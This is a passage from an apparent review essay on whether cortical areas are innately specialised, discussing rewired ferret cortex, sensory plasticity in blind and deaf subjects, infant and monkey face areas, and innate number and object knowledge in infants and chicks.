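The ferrets meet the first criterion, though only because of surgery, and their orientation map looks like a new computation. Makin and Krakauer think the case fails the third criterion. The lesion test only required the ferrets to detect a light, which they could do without a map of edge angles. On this reading, the auditory cortex applied a general operation, detecting a signal, to an unfamiliar input.

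This somewhat underrates the ferrets, because telling fine stripes from coarse ones takes more than detecting light. But it does not require cells that prefer particular angles, so the experiments do not show that the most V1-like feature of the rewired cortex guided behaviour.

In a passage that Makin and Krakauer quote, Sur's group had itself suggested that primary sensory areas perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". A1 and V1 share the main features of the canonical microcircuit, so A1 may have processed visual input well because it already had most of the necessary wiring.

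It is also unclear how foreign visual input is to a ferret's auditory cortex. In normal ferrets, 15 to 20 per cent of neurons in the primary auditory areas are sensitive to visual stimuli, according to *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009). Sharma and colleagues saw no visual activity in their two normal animals, but their method measured the combined activity of many cells and could have missed a scattered minority. These existing inputs probably don't explain the orientation maps, since the surgery provided a far larger source of visual signals.

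### Stronger connections instead of new ones

Makin and Krakauer propose instead that experience strengthens connections an area already has. In the touch cortex of mice, for example, some cells in each whisker's barrel also respond to neighbouring whiskers. In one experiment, researchers destroyed a single barrel by causing a stroke, and no additional cells in the surrounding barrels began to respond to the whisker it had served. When the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, so that the mouse had to rely on that one, the cells that already responded to it did so more strongly.

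They interpret a classic experiment by Hubel and Wiesel in the same way. When a kitten has one eye closed for its first months, nearly all cells in its V1 come to respond only to the open eye. Most V1 cells in a normal cat already respond to both eyes to some degree, so the open eye needs no new connections to dominate them, although textbooks often describe the change as a takeover.

A simple example shows how strengthening can produce what looks like a new function. Suppose that a cell in visual cortex receives strong input from sight, v, and weak input from touch, t:

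r = 0.9v + 0.1t

When the visual input v and the touch input are both 1, the cell's response r is 1. In a blind person v is 0, and the response falls to 0.1. Homeostatic mechanisms adjust a neuron's sensitivity to keep its average activity steady. If this cell makes all its synapses ten times as strong, touch alone will bring its response back to 1. A brain scan would then show a large response to touch where a sighted person has almost none, even though the cell has gained no connections.

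Multiplying the strength of every synapse by ten cannot by itself explain why a cell responds selectively, because it does not change which of the remaining inputs drives the cell most. If a cell in a blind person's visual cortex responds selectively, for instance to complicated sentences, either its inputs were already selective or learning has changed their relative strengths.

### Touch, sound and language in blind people

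Brain scans of people born blind have shown activity in the occipital lobe, which contains the visual cortex, while they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. Many of them read Braille, whose raised dots are about 2.3 millimetres apart, at an average of seven or eight characters a second.

Activity on a scan does not prove that an area contributes to a skill. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) tests this more directly by disrupting brain activity with magnetic pulses from a coil held against the head. In one experiment that Makin and Krakauer discuss, pulses over the back of the head doubled the errors blind people made reading Braille, compared with pulses fired into the air.

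Makin and Krakauer give several reasons for caution about this result. The pulses had a greater effect over the occipital lobe than over the area for touch and movement of the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were merely helping to process touch. Later, TMS over V1 also impaired blind people's processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have come from disrupted language processing. Repeated pulses can also affect regions connected to the one beneath the coil. The experiment is good evidence that some network involving the occipital lobe helps blind people read Braille, but it does not establish that V1 has become a touch area.

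In their review *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two explanations for the wider evidence. One is that each area keeps its usual task but takes its input from another sense. In blind people, for example, a visual area that detects motion responds to moving sounds and touches. Part of the upper occipital cortex that normally helps to locate things by sight helps them to locate sounds. Some regions that respond most strongly to particular categories, including faces, still do so when blind people hear or touch objects in those categories.

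Many such areas are not purely visual in sighted people. Makin and Krakauer point out that the motion area also carries information about touch and sound in sighted people, and that sighted people who learn Braille use an area associated with visual words when they read it by touch. In these cases blindness seems to have enlarged an existing capacity.

The other explanation, the cognitively pluripotent hypothesis, is that cortical areas can initially take on a wide range of unrelated functions. Its best support comes from language and mathematics, which have little in common with seeing. In people born blind, the occipital cortex responds more when words are meaningful and when grammar is more complex. Stronger responses are associated with better performance on grammatical tasks. The occipital cortex is also active during mental arithmetic and other mathematical tasks, and more so when the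 problems are harder. Different parts of it respond to language, long-term memory and tasks that need deliberate control.

Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's three criteria as a reasonable standard for reorganisation in the strict sense. But they doubt that the strengthening of existing inputs is enough to explain responses that depend on the task or its difficulty. They still use "reorganisation" in a looser sense, for a change in when an area becomes active and which other areas it works with. This usage leaves open whether the area performs a new computation.

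Their objection is a good one, but the responses to harder problems could have another source. Language and control areas elsewhere in the brain also become more active as sentences and sums get harder. If these areas send signals to visual cortex, its activity could follow theirs without helping to solve the problem. The link between occipital activity and better grammar makes this less likely, but it is only a correlation. The TMS experiments are more direct, but the pulses may affect other regions.

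### Early blindness and late blindness

If young cortex is more flexible, people born blind should use their visual cortex differently from people who lost their sight as adults. Xiao and colleagues report that this is broadly true for speech and mathematical reasoning, where people born blind have stronger or more differentiated occipital responses. Responses to moving sounds also depend on early blindness. But some people who became blind later have a region that responds to voice identity, and responses to different categories of sound change in much the same way in both groups. So early development matters more for some functions than for others.

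Connections show a similar mixture of stability and change. When sighted people rest, activity rises and falls together in places in V1 and neighbouring areas that represent the same part of the visual field, so researchers can use these correlations to recover the map of the visual field. The same pattern appears in people who became blind early, and even in people born without eyes. This is strong evidence that the broad layout of the map does not depend on visual experience, and it fits the innate architecture described in the previous section.

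Activity in the occipital cortex is more closely correlated with activity in areas for language and deliberate control in blind people than in sighted people. The pluripotent hypothesis predicts this if those areas now supply the occipital cortex's main input. But activity in two regions can also be correlated because a third region drives both, so the correlation does not show that new fibres have grown. Scans of the brain's long-distance fibres have mostly found losses in the visual pathways, and they have not yet explained how the visual cortex becomes involved in language.

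Blindness also changes what a child learns. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* gives the example of a blind baby who recognises her father by his footsteps, where a sighted baby would recognise his face. Her visual cortex develops while she practises different skills, so differences in how it responds need not be a direct result of blindness.

### Restoring a lost sense

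Makin and Krakauer cite children born with cataracts who had them removed as late as age 12. The children could see something immediately after surgery, and even experienced a visual illusion that depends on perspective. If other functions had taken over their visual cortex, the surgery should have done little good. Some light may have reached their eyes before surgery, but experiments in fish have shown that working visual circuits can develop without neural activity.

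However, *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* notes that people who gain pattern vision late usually have severe visual impairments. Among children born with dense cataracts in both eyes, each week of delay before surgery reduces the sharpness of the vision they eventually attain. This may be because the visual cortex needs visual experience early in life to develop fully, rather than because hearing or touch has taken it over. The evidence from cataract surgery counts against a complete change of function but is compatible with a partial one.

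Experiments on deaf cats allow a more controlled comparison, because researchers can temporarily switch off small areas of cortex by cooling them. In three cats deafened eight days after birth, cooling an area that normally helps to locate sounds almost abolished their ability to locate lights on the opposite side. In hearing cats, the same cooling affected the ability to locate sounds but not lights. The area still helped the deaf cats locate things, but by sight instead of hearing. Hearing cats also had some cells there that responded to sight, though fewer than deaf cats had.

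Cooling A1 made no significant difference to the deaf cats' vision, in sharp contrast to the ferret results. Surgery had sent the ferrets' retinal signals directly to the auditory thalamus, a pathway that deafness does not create. Cooling a visual area instead left both deaf and hearing cats unable to locate lights on the opposite side, so the deaf cats' auditory cortex could not support this ability without visual areas. In another study, an auditory area in cats born deaf had a larger share of visual responses than normal, but it still responded to cochlear implant signals much as it did in hearing cats.

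### Brain maps before and after amputation

Amputation has long been a textbook example of cortical reorganisation in adults. The touch and motor cortex contain maps of the body in which the hand lies near the face, and earlier studies suggested that the face's area expands into the hand's after an arm is lost. But most studies of human amputees compared them with other people and had no scans of their brains from before the amputation.

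In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults before they had an arm amputated and for up to five years afterwards. The participants moved their fingers and lips in the scanner, and after the operation they tried to move the fingers of the missing hand. The activity patterns for individual fingers remained very similar, and the lip area did not spread into the hand area.

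Three people are a small sample, but measuring each person before and after surgery removes the main weakness of the earlier comparisons. The result is strong evidence that losing a limb need not erase or replace the adult map. It is less relevant to whether young cortical areas are interchangeable, because these adults had used the hand for years and trying to move a missing hand may still activate its part of the map.

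### Shared operations and unlimited flexibility

The rewired ferret experiment can support a common computation across sensory areas, but it doesn't show that any part of the cortex can do any job, as people often claim. Sur's group proposed that A1 can process sight because it already performs similar operations to V1. If so, the two areas share a computation, as cortical uniformity predicts, but an area with a different circuit might fail at the same job.

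Whether rewired A1 meets Makin and Krakauer's second criterion, a new computation, depends on what counts as a computation. Normal A1 has no map of edge angles, so the rewired area acquired a new computation if the term means detecting edges. But if it means a general procedure for finding patterns in any input, A1 performed it all along, as a believer in one cortical learning algorithm would expect. If the whole cortex ran that algorithm, no area could meet the criterion at the level of the algorithm, however many new skills it learned. So a verdict of "no reorganisation" does not by itself count against cortical uniformity.

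The evidence from blindness and deafness counts against the strongest form of the claim that cortical areas are interchangeable early in development. Areas that lose their usual sense often keep the same kind of task, and the auditory cortex of deaf cats did not replace their visual cortex. These limits may come from differences in circuits between areas, or from long-distance connections that determine which signals an area can receive. Such connections would limit an area even if all of the cortex ran the same learning algorithm.

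A fair test of whether A1 and V1 are interchangeable would give both areas the same visual signals and the same amount of practice, then compare the animals' acuity, shape recognition and speed of learning. The ferret experiments could not do this because the two areas received input from different classes of retinal cell. The experiments also did not measure how individual synapses changed, so the orientation maps do not show that A1 and V1 use the same learning rule.

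The ferret experiments also don't show what would happen outside sensory cortex. Makin and Krakauer consider it an open question whether visual signals sent to the prefrontal cortex would have produced the same result. If that cortex developed orientation maps and the animal could see with it, the case for a computation shared beyond the sensory areas would be much stronger. A failure would be harder to interpret unless researchers could also show that V1 could have learned from signals arriving in the same form and at the same age.

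## Are face areas and similar regions present from birth?

In almost every sighted adult, a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain, called the fusiform face area (FFA), responds much more to faces than to other things. Similar patches respond most to bodies, scenes or written words. These category-selective areas are an important test of whether the cortex has innate structure, because each seems specialized and appears in much the same place in different people. Monkeys that never see faces don't develop normal face areas, so experience matters. But human infants have face-selective responses within a few months of birth, and in people born blind, about the same place responds to the feel of a face.

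### How researchers find a face area

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which accompany neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. To find a face area, researchers show someone faces and other images, then look for voxels that respond most to the faces. A comparison with landscapes alone cannot show that a region is selective for faces, because a region that responds to any small round object would also respond more to faces than to landscapes.

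Random noise can also make voxels appear face-selective. Suppose 1,000 voxels contain only noise. The 50 with the greatest apparent preference for faces will average about two standard deviations above the mean, but in a second set of scans their preference will be close to zero. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, avoided this problem by using most of an infant's data to choose the top 5 per cent of voxels and the remaining data to measure those voxels' responses. They counted a region as face-selective only if it responded more to faces than to bodies, to objects and to scenes.

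The consistent location of these areas needs an explanation, but they did not necessarily evolve for their present function. The visual word form area, which responds most to written words, usually lies in the same part of the left hemisphere. Yet people invented writing only about 5,000 years ago, as Ghuman, Fiez and Boring point out in *The reading brain* (2026), and few could read until the past few hundred years.

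### Three explanations

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the face area:

- Innate circuit: genes build a circuit that is tuned to faces before the animal has seen one. Experience may refine it or keep it working.
- Innate connections: the future face area is not yet tuned to faces, but its long-distance connections, perhaps to areas that handle social information, make it the place where learning about faces happens.
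- General maps: the visual cortex starts with maps of the visual field and simple preferences for size and shape. Faces end up in one part of these maps because of where infants look and what they see.

If the circuit for recognizing faces is innate, an animal that has never seen a face should still have a face area, unless the area has been lost through disuse. The animal should not have one if only connections or general maps are innate. Innate connections and general maps are harder to tell apart as explanations, and both are compatible with having no face area at birth.

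### Faces in the first months

Two other teams have studied infants of similar ages. Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, used fMRI but looked for patterns of activity instead of selective areas.

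| Study | Method | Infants analysed | What they saw | Earliest clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosakowski and colleagues | fMRI, selective areas | 33, aged 2 to 9 months | Videos of faces, bodies, objects and scenes | Face-selective responses at 2 to 5 months |
| Yan and colleagues | EEG | 45, aged 3 to 15 months | Grey pictures of faces, limbs, corridors, characters and cars | Face responses at 4 to 6 months |
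| O'Doherty and colleagues | fMRI, activity patterns | 101 at 2 months, 44 at 9 months | Pictures from 12 categories, without human faces | Distinct patterns for categories at 2 months |

Awake babies seldom keep still in a scanner. Kosakowski and colleagues got usable data from 65 infants, but only 33 had enough for the test of selective areas. The younger half already had face-selective responses near the adult FFA and in the superior temporal sulcus (STS), a groove on the side of the brain that also responds to voices in adults. The medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in social judgements, also responded more to faces than to objects, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much data each infant contributed. The occipital face area, a smaller region further back, was selective for faces only in the older half.

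An earlier study, *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* (Deen, Richardson and colleagues, 2017), found a preference for faces but not full selectivity. Arcaro and Livingstone, the main defenders of the general-maps explanation, think such early responses may reflect motion and simple image features. Kosakowski and colleagues' comparison of faces with moving toys, hands and feet makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since a child's changing expression and a moving toy differ in shape and motion as well as in category.

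Yan and colleagues used still pictures that they had largely matched for brightness, contrast and fine detail. A new picture appeared 4.286 times a second, and every fifth one came from the same category, such as faces. If the brain responded the same way to every picture, its activity would rise and fall 4.286 times a second. A different response to faces would add a second rhythm at a fifth of that rate, 0.857 times a second.

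The 17 infants aged three to four months showed the faster rhythm, so they were seeing the pictures, but they showed no reliable face rhythm. The face rhythm appeared at four to six months, and responses to limbs and corridors followed at six to eight months. This order roughly matches what babies see. Recordings from head-mounted cameras suggest that faces make up about 25 per cent of what infants see in their first three months, and hands less than 10 per cent. By 12 to 15 months, each makes up about 20 per cent.

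The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kosakowski and colleagues' younger group included infants older than four months, and a three-second video gives an infant's slow visual system more input than a picture shown for a quarter of a second. EEG may also miss a small source on the underside of the brain. Even a face area present at two months would not have to be innate, because a baby who is awake for eight hours a day and sees faces for a quarter of that time has seen about 120 hours of faces by then.

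### Telling categories apart without a selective area

A region can distinguish between two categories without being selective for either. Suppose four voxels respond to cats with strengths of 3, 1, 3 and 1, and to trees with strengths of 1, 3, 1 and 3. The average response is 2 for both, so the region is not selective, but anyone who knows the two patterns can tell which picture was shown. Working out the category from the pattern is called decoding. A selective area would respond strongly throughout to one category and weakly to the rest.

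O'Doherty and colleagues tested for distinct patterns by scanning 130 two-month-olds, and could analyse data from 101. The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees, food and shopping carts. The researchers left out human faces because they wanted a broader range of categories and earlier studies had covered faces.

In the ventral visual cortex, which lies on the underside of the brain and includes the FFA, pictures from the same category produced more similar activity patterns than pictures from different categories. The patterns also distinguished animals from inanimate things. After the researchers controlled for size, elongation, colour and compactness, the patterns' correlation with a simple animate-or-inanimate division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

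These patterns were very faint in the youngest infants. The average correlations between different infants' responses ranged from −0.008 to 0.008, about a seventh of the adult range, and the team could detect the structure only by averaging over 14,108 pairs of scans. The averaged structure was reliable, since the results from one half of the infants matched those from the other half well. The study shows that two-month-old cortex contains information about categories, but not that it contains category-selective areas or that the infants understand the categories.

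Another part of the visual cortex, on the side of the brain, showed no such structure at two months, although the scanner's signal was about as good there as in early visual areas. Clíona O'Doherty told The Transmitter that infants might have structure there that varies too much between individuals to show up in an average. If the region does develop late, the visual cortex cannot simply mature one stage at a time from simple features to complex ones. The late appearance of the occipital face area is also evidence against that order, but the area is small and hard to find even in adults.

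### Monkeys that had never seen a face

*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes three macaques raised without seeing faces except during tests. The staff who fed and played with them wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The tests took up at most two hours a week, and faces appeared for a small part of that time.

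The normally raised macaques had four or five face patches along the superior temporal sulcus, but the face-deprived macaques had weak, inconsistent or no face patches, there or anywhere else. The areas where their face patches would usually form still responded to faces, though less than to hands or objects. Their patches for hands, bodies and scenes were in roughly the usual places, and their hand patches were larger than normal on average. The team could map the visual field in the cortex of two of the three face-deprived monkeys, and those maps were normal.

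This is what the empty-start claim predicts, and the normal hand and scene patches show that the monkeys' visual cortex had not simply failed to develop. A defender of an innate face circuit can reply that the circuit was present at birth and deteriorated without use, much as a closed eye loses its influence over V1. Arcaro and colleagues answer that nobody has found category-selective patches in newborns. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (2017) reports repeated scans of four normally raised infants, two of them from the age of ten days, in which face patches emerged only over the first five or six months.

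The reply is strong but not conclusive. Other researchers have recorded from individual face-selective neurons in macaques less than six weeks old, and a scanner would miss such cells if they were few or scattered. An innate circuit could also mature late, as teeth do, and need the sight of faces to finish developing. That version is hard to refute, but it gives genes a much smaller role than the original proposal did.

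The face-deprived monkeys also looked longer at hands than at faces when pictures contained both, whereas normal monkeys looked longer at the faces. The deprived monkeys never developed normal face areas, even after later exposure to faces. In contrast, people who have cataracts removed by the age of two have normal FFA responses as adults, according to Kosakowski and colleagues. Perhaps the monkeys' cortex had already specialised in hands and other things they had seen, whereas a child with dense cataracts has seen nothing clearly enough for it to compete with faces for cortical space.

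### Areas for symbols, Pokémon and words

Experience can also create areas for things that no ancestor saw. In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024), Arcaro and Livingstone describe young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart and developed areas selective for them in similar places across monkeys. Adults who spent much of their childhood playing Pokémon have areas selective for the game's characters. People develop a word area only if they learn to read.

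Evolution cannot have prepared circuits for any of these, so consistent location and strong selectivity do not prove that a circuit is innate. Something must still guide learning to the same place each time. For words, there is good evidence that the cortex's connections help do this. In 2016, Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported scans of children at about age five, before they could read, and again at about eight. The connections of each child's cortex at five predicted where the word area would later appear. Ghuman and colleagues cite similar evidence from infants and suggest that these connections evolved for older skills that link sight to language, such as naming objects and matching lip movements to speech sounds.

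Maps of the visual field also help to explain where the word area is. Reading requires fine detail, so people look straight at the words they read, and the word area lies in a part of the cortex that favours central vision. The word area is usually on the left, where most people also process language. Connections to language areas explain this better than the maps alone, because both hemispheres have a part that favours central vision.

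### From central vision to a face patch

Arcaro and Livingstone's theory begins with the maps that the visual cortex has at birth. Neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and in macaques a strip along the STS responds most strongly to the centre. A cell's receptive field, the part of the scene that affects it, is small near the centre of vision and larger towards the edge.

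Many cells in the visual cortex are end-stopped, meaning that they respond to a short line but less to one that continues past the ends of their preferred region. A curve can excite such a cell strongly because it bends away before it reaches the inhibitory zones at the ends. A small calculation shows why the size of the receptive field matters. At a distance x from the point where it touches a straight line, a curve of radius R has moved away from the line by about

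x² / 2R

Suppose that a cell's excitatory strip extends 0.02 degrees to either side of its midline. To excite the cell, a curve must stay inside the strip for the first 0.1 degrees from the middle, which requires a radius of more than 0.25 degrees. To avoid inhibition, it must have left the strip by 0.2 degrees, which requires a radius of less than 1 degree. An iris seen from a metre away has a radius of about a third of a degree, which is within this range. If the receptive field is ten times larger, the cell prefers much gentler curves, with radii between 2.5 and 10 degrees. A map of the visual field therefore comes with a preference for small, tightly curved shapes near the centre and for large, straighter ones towards the edge.

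According to the theory, experience then turns this preference into a face patch:

1. An infant looks at faces often, so their images repeatedly fall on central vision.
2. Cells in the part of the map that favours central vision respond to the eyes, mouth and outline, because these are small and curved.
3. Features of a face appear together, so the synapses that carry them are active together and grow stronger.
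4. Nearby cells connect with one another and compete, which gathers similar responses into a patch.
5. Responses to round things that the infant seldom sees, such as clocks, weaken by comparison.

Scenes fill the whole visual field and contain many long, straight edges, so the same process should place scene areas where the map favours the periphery. The positions Arcaro and colleagues measured fit this account. Face patches favoured central vision, scene patches favoured the periphery, and hand patches covered both.

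The theory requires infants to look at faces before they have a face patch, and normal monkeys did. Arcaro and Livingstone attribute this to simple visual preferences and to the rewards that come with faces, though newborns' interest in face-like patterns could also have an innate source outside the cortex. The early response to faces in the medial prefrontal cortex is harder for the theory to explain. Arcaro and Livingstone speculate that frontal areas inherit their organisation from visual areas, but the infant scans showed face responses in both at the youngest ages, with no sign that the visual responses came first.

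### Face responses in people born blind

If central vision determines where the face area develops, people who have never seen should not have one in the usual place. But in 2020, N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues reported that in people born blind, touching faces produced face-selective responses near the usual site of the FFA. Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain* describes the experiment, in which 15 people born blind and 15 sighted people felt 3D-printed faces and other objects on a turntable inside a scanner. Kanwisher told MIT News that visual input is "not necessary to develop this particular patch", though it probably plays a role in people who can see.

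Sound can have a similar effect. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, used a device that turns camera images into tones, using pitch and the balance between the ears to indicate position. After ten hours of training, six blind people could recognise simple drawings of faces, houses and geometric shapes by ear. In all six, the left FFA responded more to faces than to houses. But only three had been blind from birth, and the others had lost their sight before age two. The participants also knew which sounds were supposed to be faces, and Plaza and colleagues acknowledge that this could have contributed to the response.

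Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, found a similar preference in seven people who had been blind from birth and had trained for about 12 hours on cartoon faces. Voices did not activate the region, although blind people rely on them to recognise others. This suggests the region responds more to the shape of a face than to a person's identity. Arbel and colleagues also note that an earlier study of touch found no face response in the ventral visual cortex of people born blind.

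The face area in blind people may be less specialised than Kanwisher's account suggests. The conference abstract *Visual experience is necessary for dissociation of responses to faces versus language* reports that in people born blind, the voxels that responded to touched faces also responded to Braille and spoken words. In sighted people, the voxels that responded to faces did not respond to words in this way. This part of the cortex may therefore develop a response to faces without vision, but not separate responses to faces and language.

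Arcaro and Livingstone explain the face responses of blind people by proposing that the brain's maps of sight, touch and hearing are aligned from early in life. Central vision and the fingertips both provide fine detail, and central vision may also align with the face in the body map. When sight is missing, touch signals could follow these links into the part of the visual cortex that would have served central vision. Activity there would then reflect the processing of fine detail, which touch and central vision share, rather than an innate preference for faces.

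They present much of this as speculation. A link between fingertips and central vision does not explain why faces produced a larger response than other objects, because the blind participants explored both with the same fingers. Learning could explain the difference, because blind people have felt their own faces and those of people close to them. Connections to areas that handle social information could also explain it, and would help to explain why the response is in the fusiform region.

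The blind participants had decades of non-visual experience with faces and were tested by touch or sound, whereas the face-deprived monkeys had little experience of seeing faces and were tested with pictures. An innate circuit that needs no experience of faces does not explain the monkey results well, and visual maps alone do not fully explain the results from blind people. Both sets of results would fit a fixed pattern of connections that lets experience from any sense build a face area. Those connections could include the aligned maps that Arcaro and Livingstone propose. This explanation would also be compatible with a single learning rule across the cortex.

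### Face units in artificial networks

Experimenters can control every image used to train an artificial network. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed all images containing faces from the training set of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Some units still became face-selective, though less so than in a normally trained network. The network could also still classify faces and tell them apart without a significant loss in performance, so the features it had learned from other objects were evidently enough for these tasks. Other researchers have found face-selective units even in untrained networks.

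A few face-selective neurons in a very young monkey would not prove that a circuit for faces had evolved, since a general visual system can produce such cells as a by-product. However, AlexNet is a poor model of a face patch because nothing in its design makes units with similar preferences cluster, as neurons do in the cortex. It therefore cannot explain why the face area is where it is.

O'Doherty and colleagues also compared their infants with AlexNet. A trained network matched the two-month-olds' activity patterns better than an untrained one did, and so did a network trained without labels, which is how babies must learn. General learning from images is therefore enough to produce features like those in the infant cortex. It is still unknown whether infants get these features from two months of seeing or are born with some of them. The most direct way to find out would be to scan newborns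 as they view the same pictures.

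## What do infants and newborn animals know before they could have learned it?

Brain scans can show which categories an infant's cortex distinguishes, but little about what the infant expects of the things it sees. Developmental psychologists study these expectations more directly by measuring what infants look at and reach for. Spelke concludes from such work that humans have a few innate systems of knowledge. However, most of the infants in these experiments were old enough to have learned what they knew. The best evidence for knowledge without experience comes from chicks that hatch in darkness, but chicks have no six-layered neocortex.

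### Six systems of core knowledge

Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, proposes six systems of core knowledge, each with its own subject:

- Objects: bodies that hold together, take up space and continue to exist when out of sight.
- Places: the layout of the surroundings and one's own position in them.
- Number: the approximate size of a set.
- Forms: the shapes of things, including their lengths and angles.
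- Agents: beings that act in order to reach goals.
- Social beings: people who engage with one another and share experiences.

The systems work automatically and unconsciously, at a level between perception and explicit belief, and persist in adults. Their content is abstract and sparse. A young infant's object system does not distinguish a toy duck from a shoe. Spelke expects such abstract content in any system that evolved in distant ancestors, because a concept such as "plant" is useful to every descendant species, while "coconut" is useful to only a few.

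In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) revised her definition of innateness after critics found fault with the original. She calls a cognitive system innate if it is present and working the first time an infant gets usable information about the things the system deals with, and learned if encounters with those things shape it. Experience may reshape a system that worked from the start, so a system can be both innate and learned.

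The definition depends on timing and does not specify where in the brain a system is. The place system, for instance, relies on cells in the hippocampus, which is not part of the neocortex. Spelke cites evidence that these cells represent possible routes in animals that have not yet taken any action.

### A screen that passes through a box

Researchers usually test what infants expect by showing them an event that should surprise them and timing how long they look. In a well-known 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. When the infants had lost interest, the researchers put a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the other, it swung the full 180 degrees, apparently passing through the box. The infants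 looked longer at the impossible event.

The infants had already grown bored with the full swing, so a simple preference for novelty should have made them look longer at the short swing. They instead looked longer at the full swing, except when the box stood beside the screen, out of its path. The researchers concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden object continues to exist and that one solid object cannot pass through another.

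That conclusion assumes that longer looking means surprise. But infants sometimes look longer at familiar things, especially when they have had too little time to take them in, and the full swing was the familiar movement. The control experiment makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because moving the box also changed what the infants saw. Researchers still disagree about whether such results reflect expectations about objects or responses to simpler features of the display, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*. Even if infants notice something odd, they may look longer because they want to explore it.

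Looking times should be checked against an independent measure of surprise, such as pupil width. However, *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* reports that the pupils of infants aged nine to ten months did not clearly respond to unexpected events in general. The infants may still have had expectations, but pupil width has not yet provided the check.

Spelke replies to critics of the method that looking is a form of exploration, which depends on what infants already know. She adds that reaching studies support all the findings about objects she cites. This is a better defence than any argument about looking alone, because reaching and looking are unlikely to share the same biases.

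Neither measure shows that the knowledge is innate, because a five-month-old who has been awake eight hours a day has had about 1,200 hours of visual experience.

### Number in the first days of life

Newborns have had much less time to learn. In 2009, Véronique Izard, Coralie Sann, Spelke and Arlette Streri played newborns sequences of repeated syllables, then showed them pictures containing a matching or different number of objects. The babies looked longer at the matching pictures, such as 4 objects after 4 syllables or 12 after 12. According to *Number-action coupling across the lifespan*, they were one to four days old and showed this preference when one number was three times the other. They did not reliably show it when one number was only twice the other.

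A fetus can hear, so these babies might have learned something about sequences of sounds before birth, but they could hardly have learned how sounds correspond to visible objects. Their ability to match the two may not be specific to number, however. Streri, de Hevia and colleagues (2013) conclude in *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* that newborns can match several kinds of information across the senses. A newborn might therefore use a general sense of quantity to link a large amount of sound with a large amount to see.

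The results are also hard to interpret because they go in opposite directions. Newborns looked longer at what matched, while the five-month-olds in the drawbridge experiment looked longer at a seemingly impossible event. Both can be reasonable, since babies may prefer the familiar in one task and the strange in another. But if either preference counts as evidence of knowledge, a result is convincing only when the researchers predicted its direction in advance.

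### Chicks that hatch in the dark

Experimenters can't raise human babies in darkness to find out what they know on first sight, but they can do this with chicks, which can walk within hours of hatching. They keep the chicks in the dark until the test and then see what the chicks approach.

Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024), in *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, placed each chick between two screens of flashing dots. On one screen the number of dots changed between 4 and 12, and on the other it stayed the same. The size, spacing and overall outline of the dots varied at random on both, so the screens differed only in whether the number changed. Earlier work had found that male chicks are more attracted to novelty than females, so the researchers predicted that males and females would prefer opposite screens.

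The 45 females spent about two thirds of their choice time near the constant number, and the 41 males spent about two thirds of theirs near the changing one, though the result for males only just reached statistical significance. The sexes also differed in which screen they approached first, when they had had little time to learn during the test. In a separate group of females, changing and constant numbers produced different gene activity in several brain regions, including the visual Wulst, the bird's counterpart of V1. This is the most convincing evidence here that an animal can respond to number without visual experience. It doesn't prove that evolution selected for a number system, because units tuned to number can also emerge in artificial networks not trained to count, as Lorenzi and colleagues note.

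Chicks can use quantity in more than one way. In *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks*, Loconsole, Tedaldi and Regolin (2026) gave two groups of 35 chicks, all a day old, a choice between 5 and 9 items. One group had spent its first day with seven red balls and imprinted on them, which means the chicks came to treat the balls as companions. These chicks spent about a minute longer near 9 balls than near 5. The other group had been in the dark before watching pictures of even numbers of shapes for an hour. These chicks spent nearly a minute longer near 5 shapes than near 9.

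The researchers attribute the second preference to symmetry. Five items, unlike nine, cannot be split into equal groups of more than one, so a set of five looks irregular after a series of even numbers. The irregular set was also the smaller one here, though an earlier study had found the same preference when the irregular set was larger. Loconsole and colleagues did not control for total area or outline, and both groups of chicks had seen objects before the test. The results show that chicks can respond to quantity on the first day of life, but are weaker evidence for an innate sense of number than the dark-hatched chicks' response to dots.

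Chicks without visual experience also prefer objects that start moving on their own or change speed without being pushed, and newborn babies show similar preferences, according to the review of earlier work in Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023), *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*. These movements are signs of a living thing, as is upward movement, because an insect needs its own energy to climb while a stone can fall without any. In an earlier experiment, newly hatched chicks approached upward-moving discs more than downward-moving ones.

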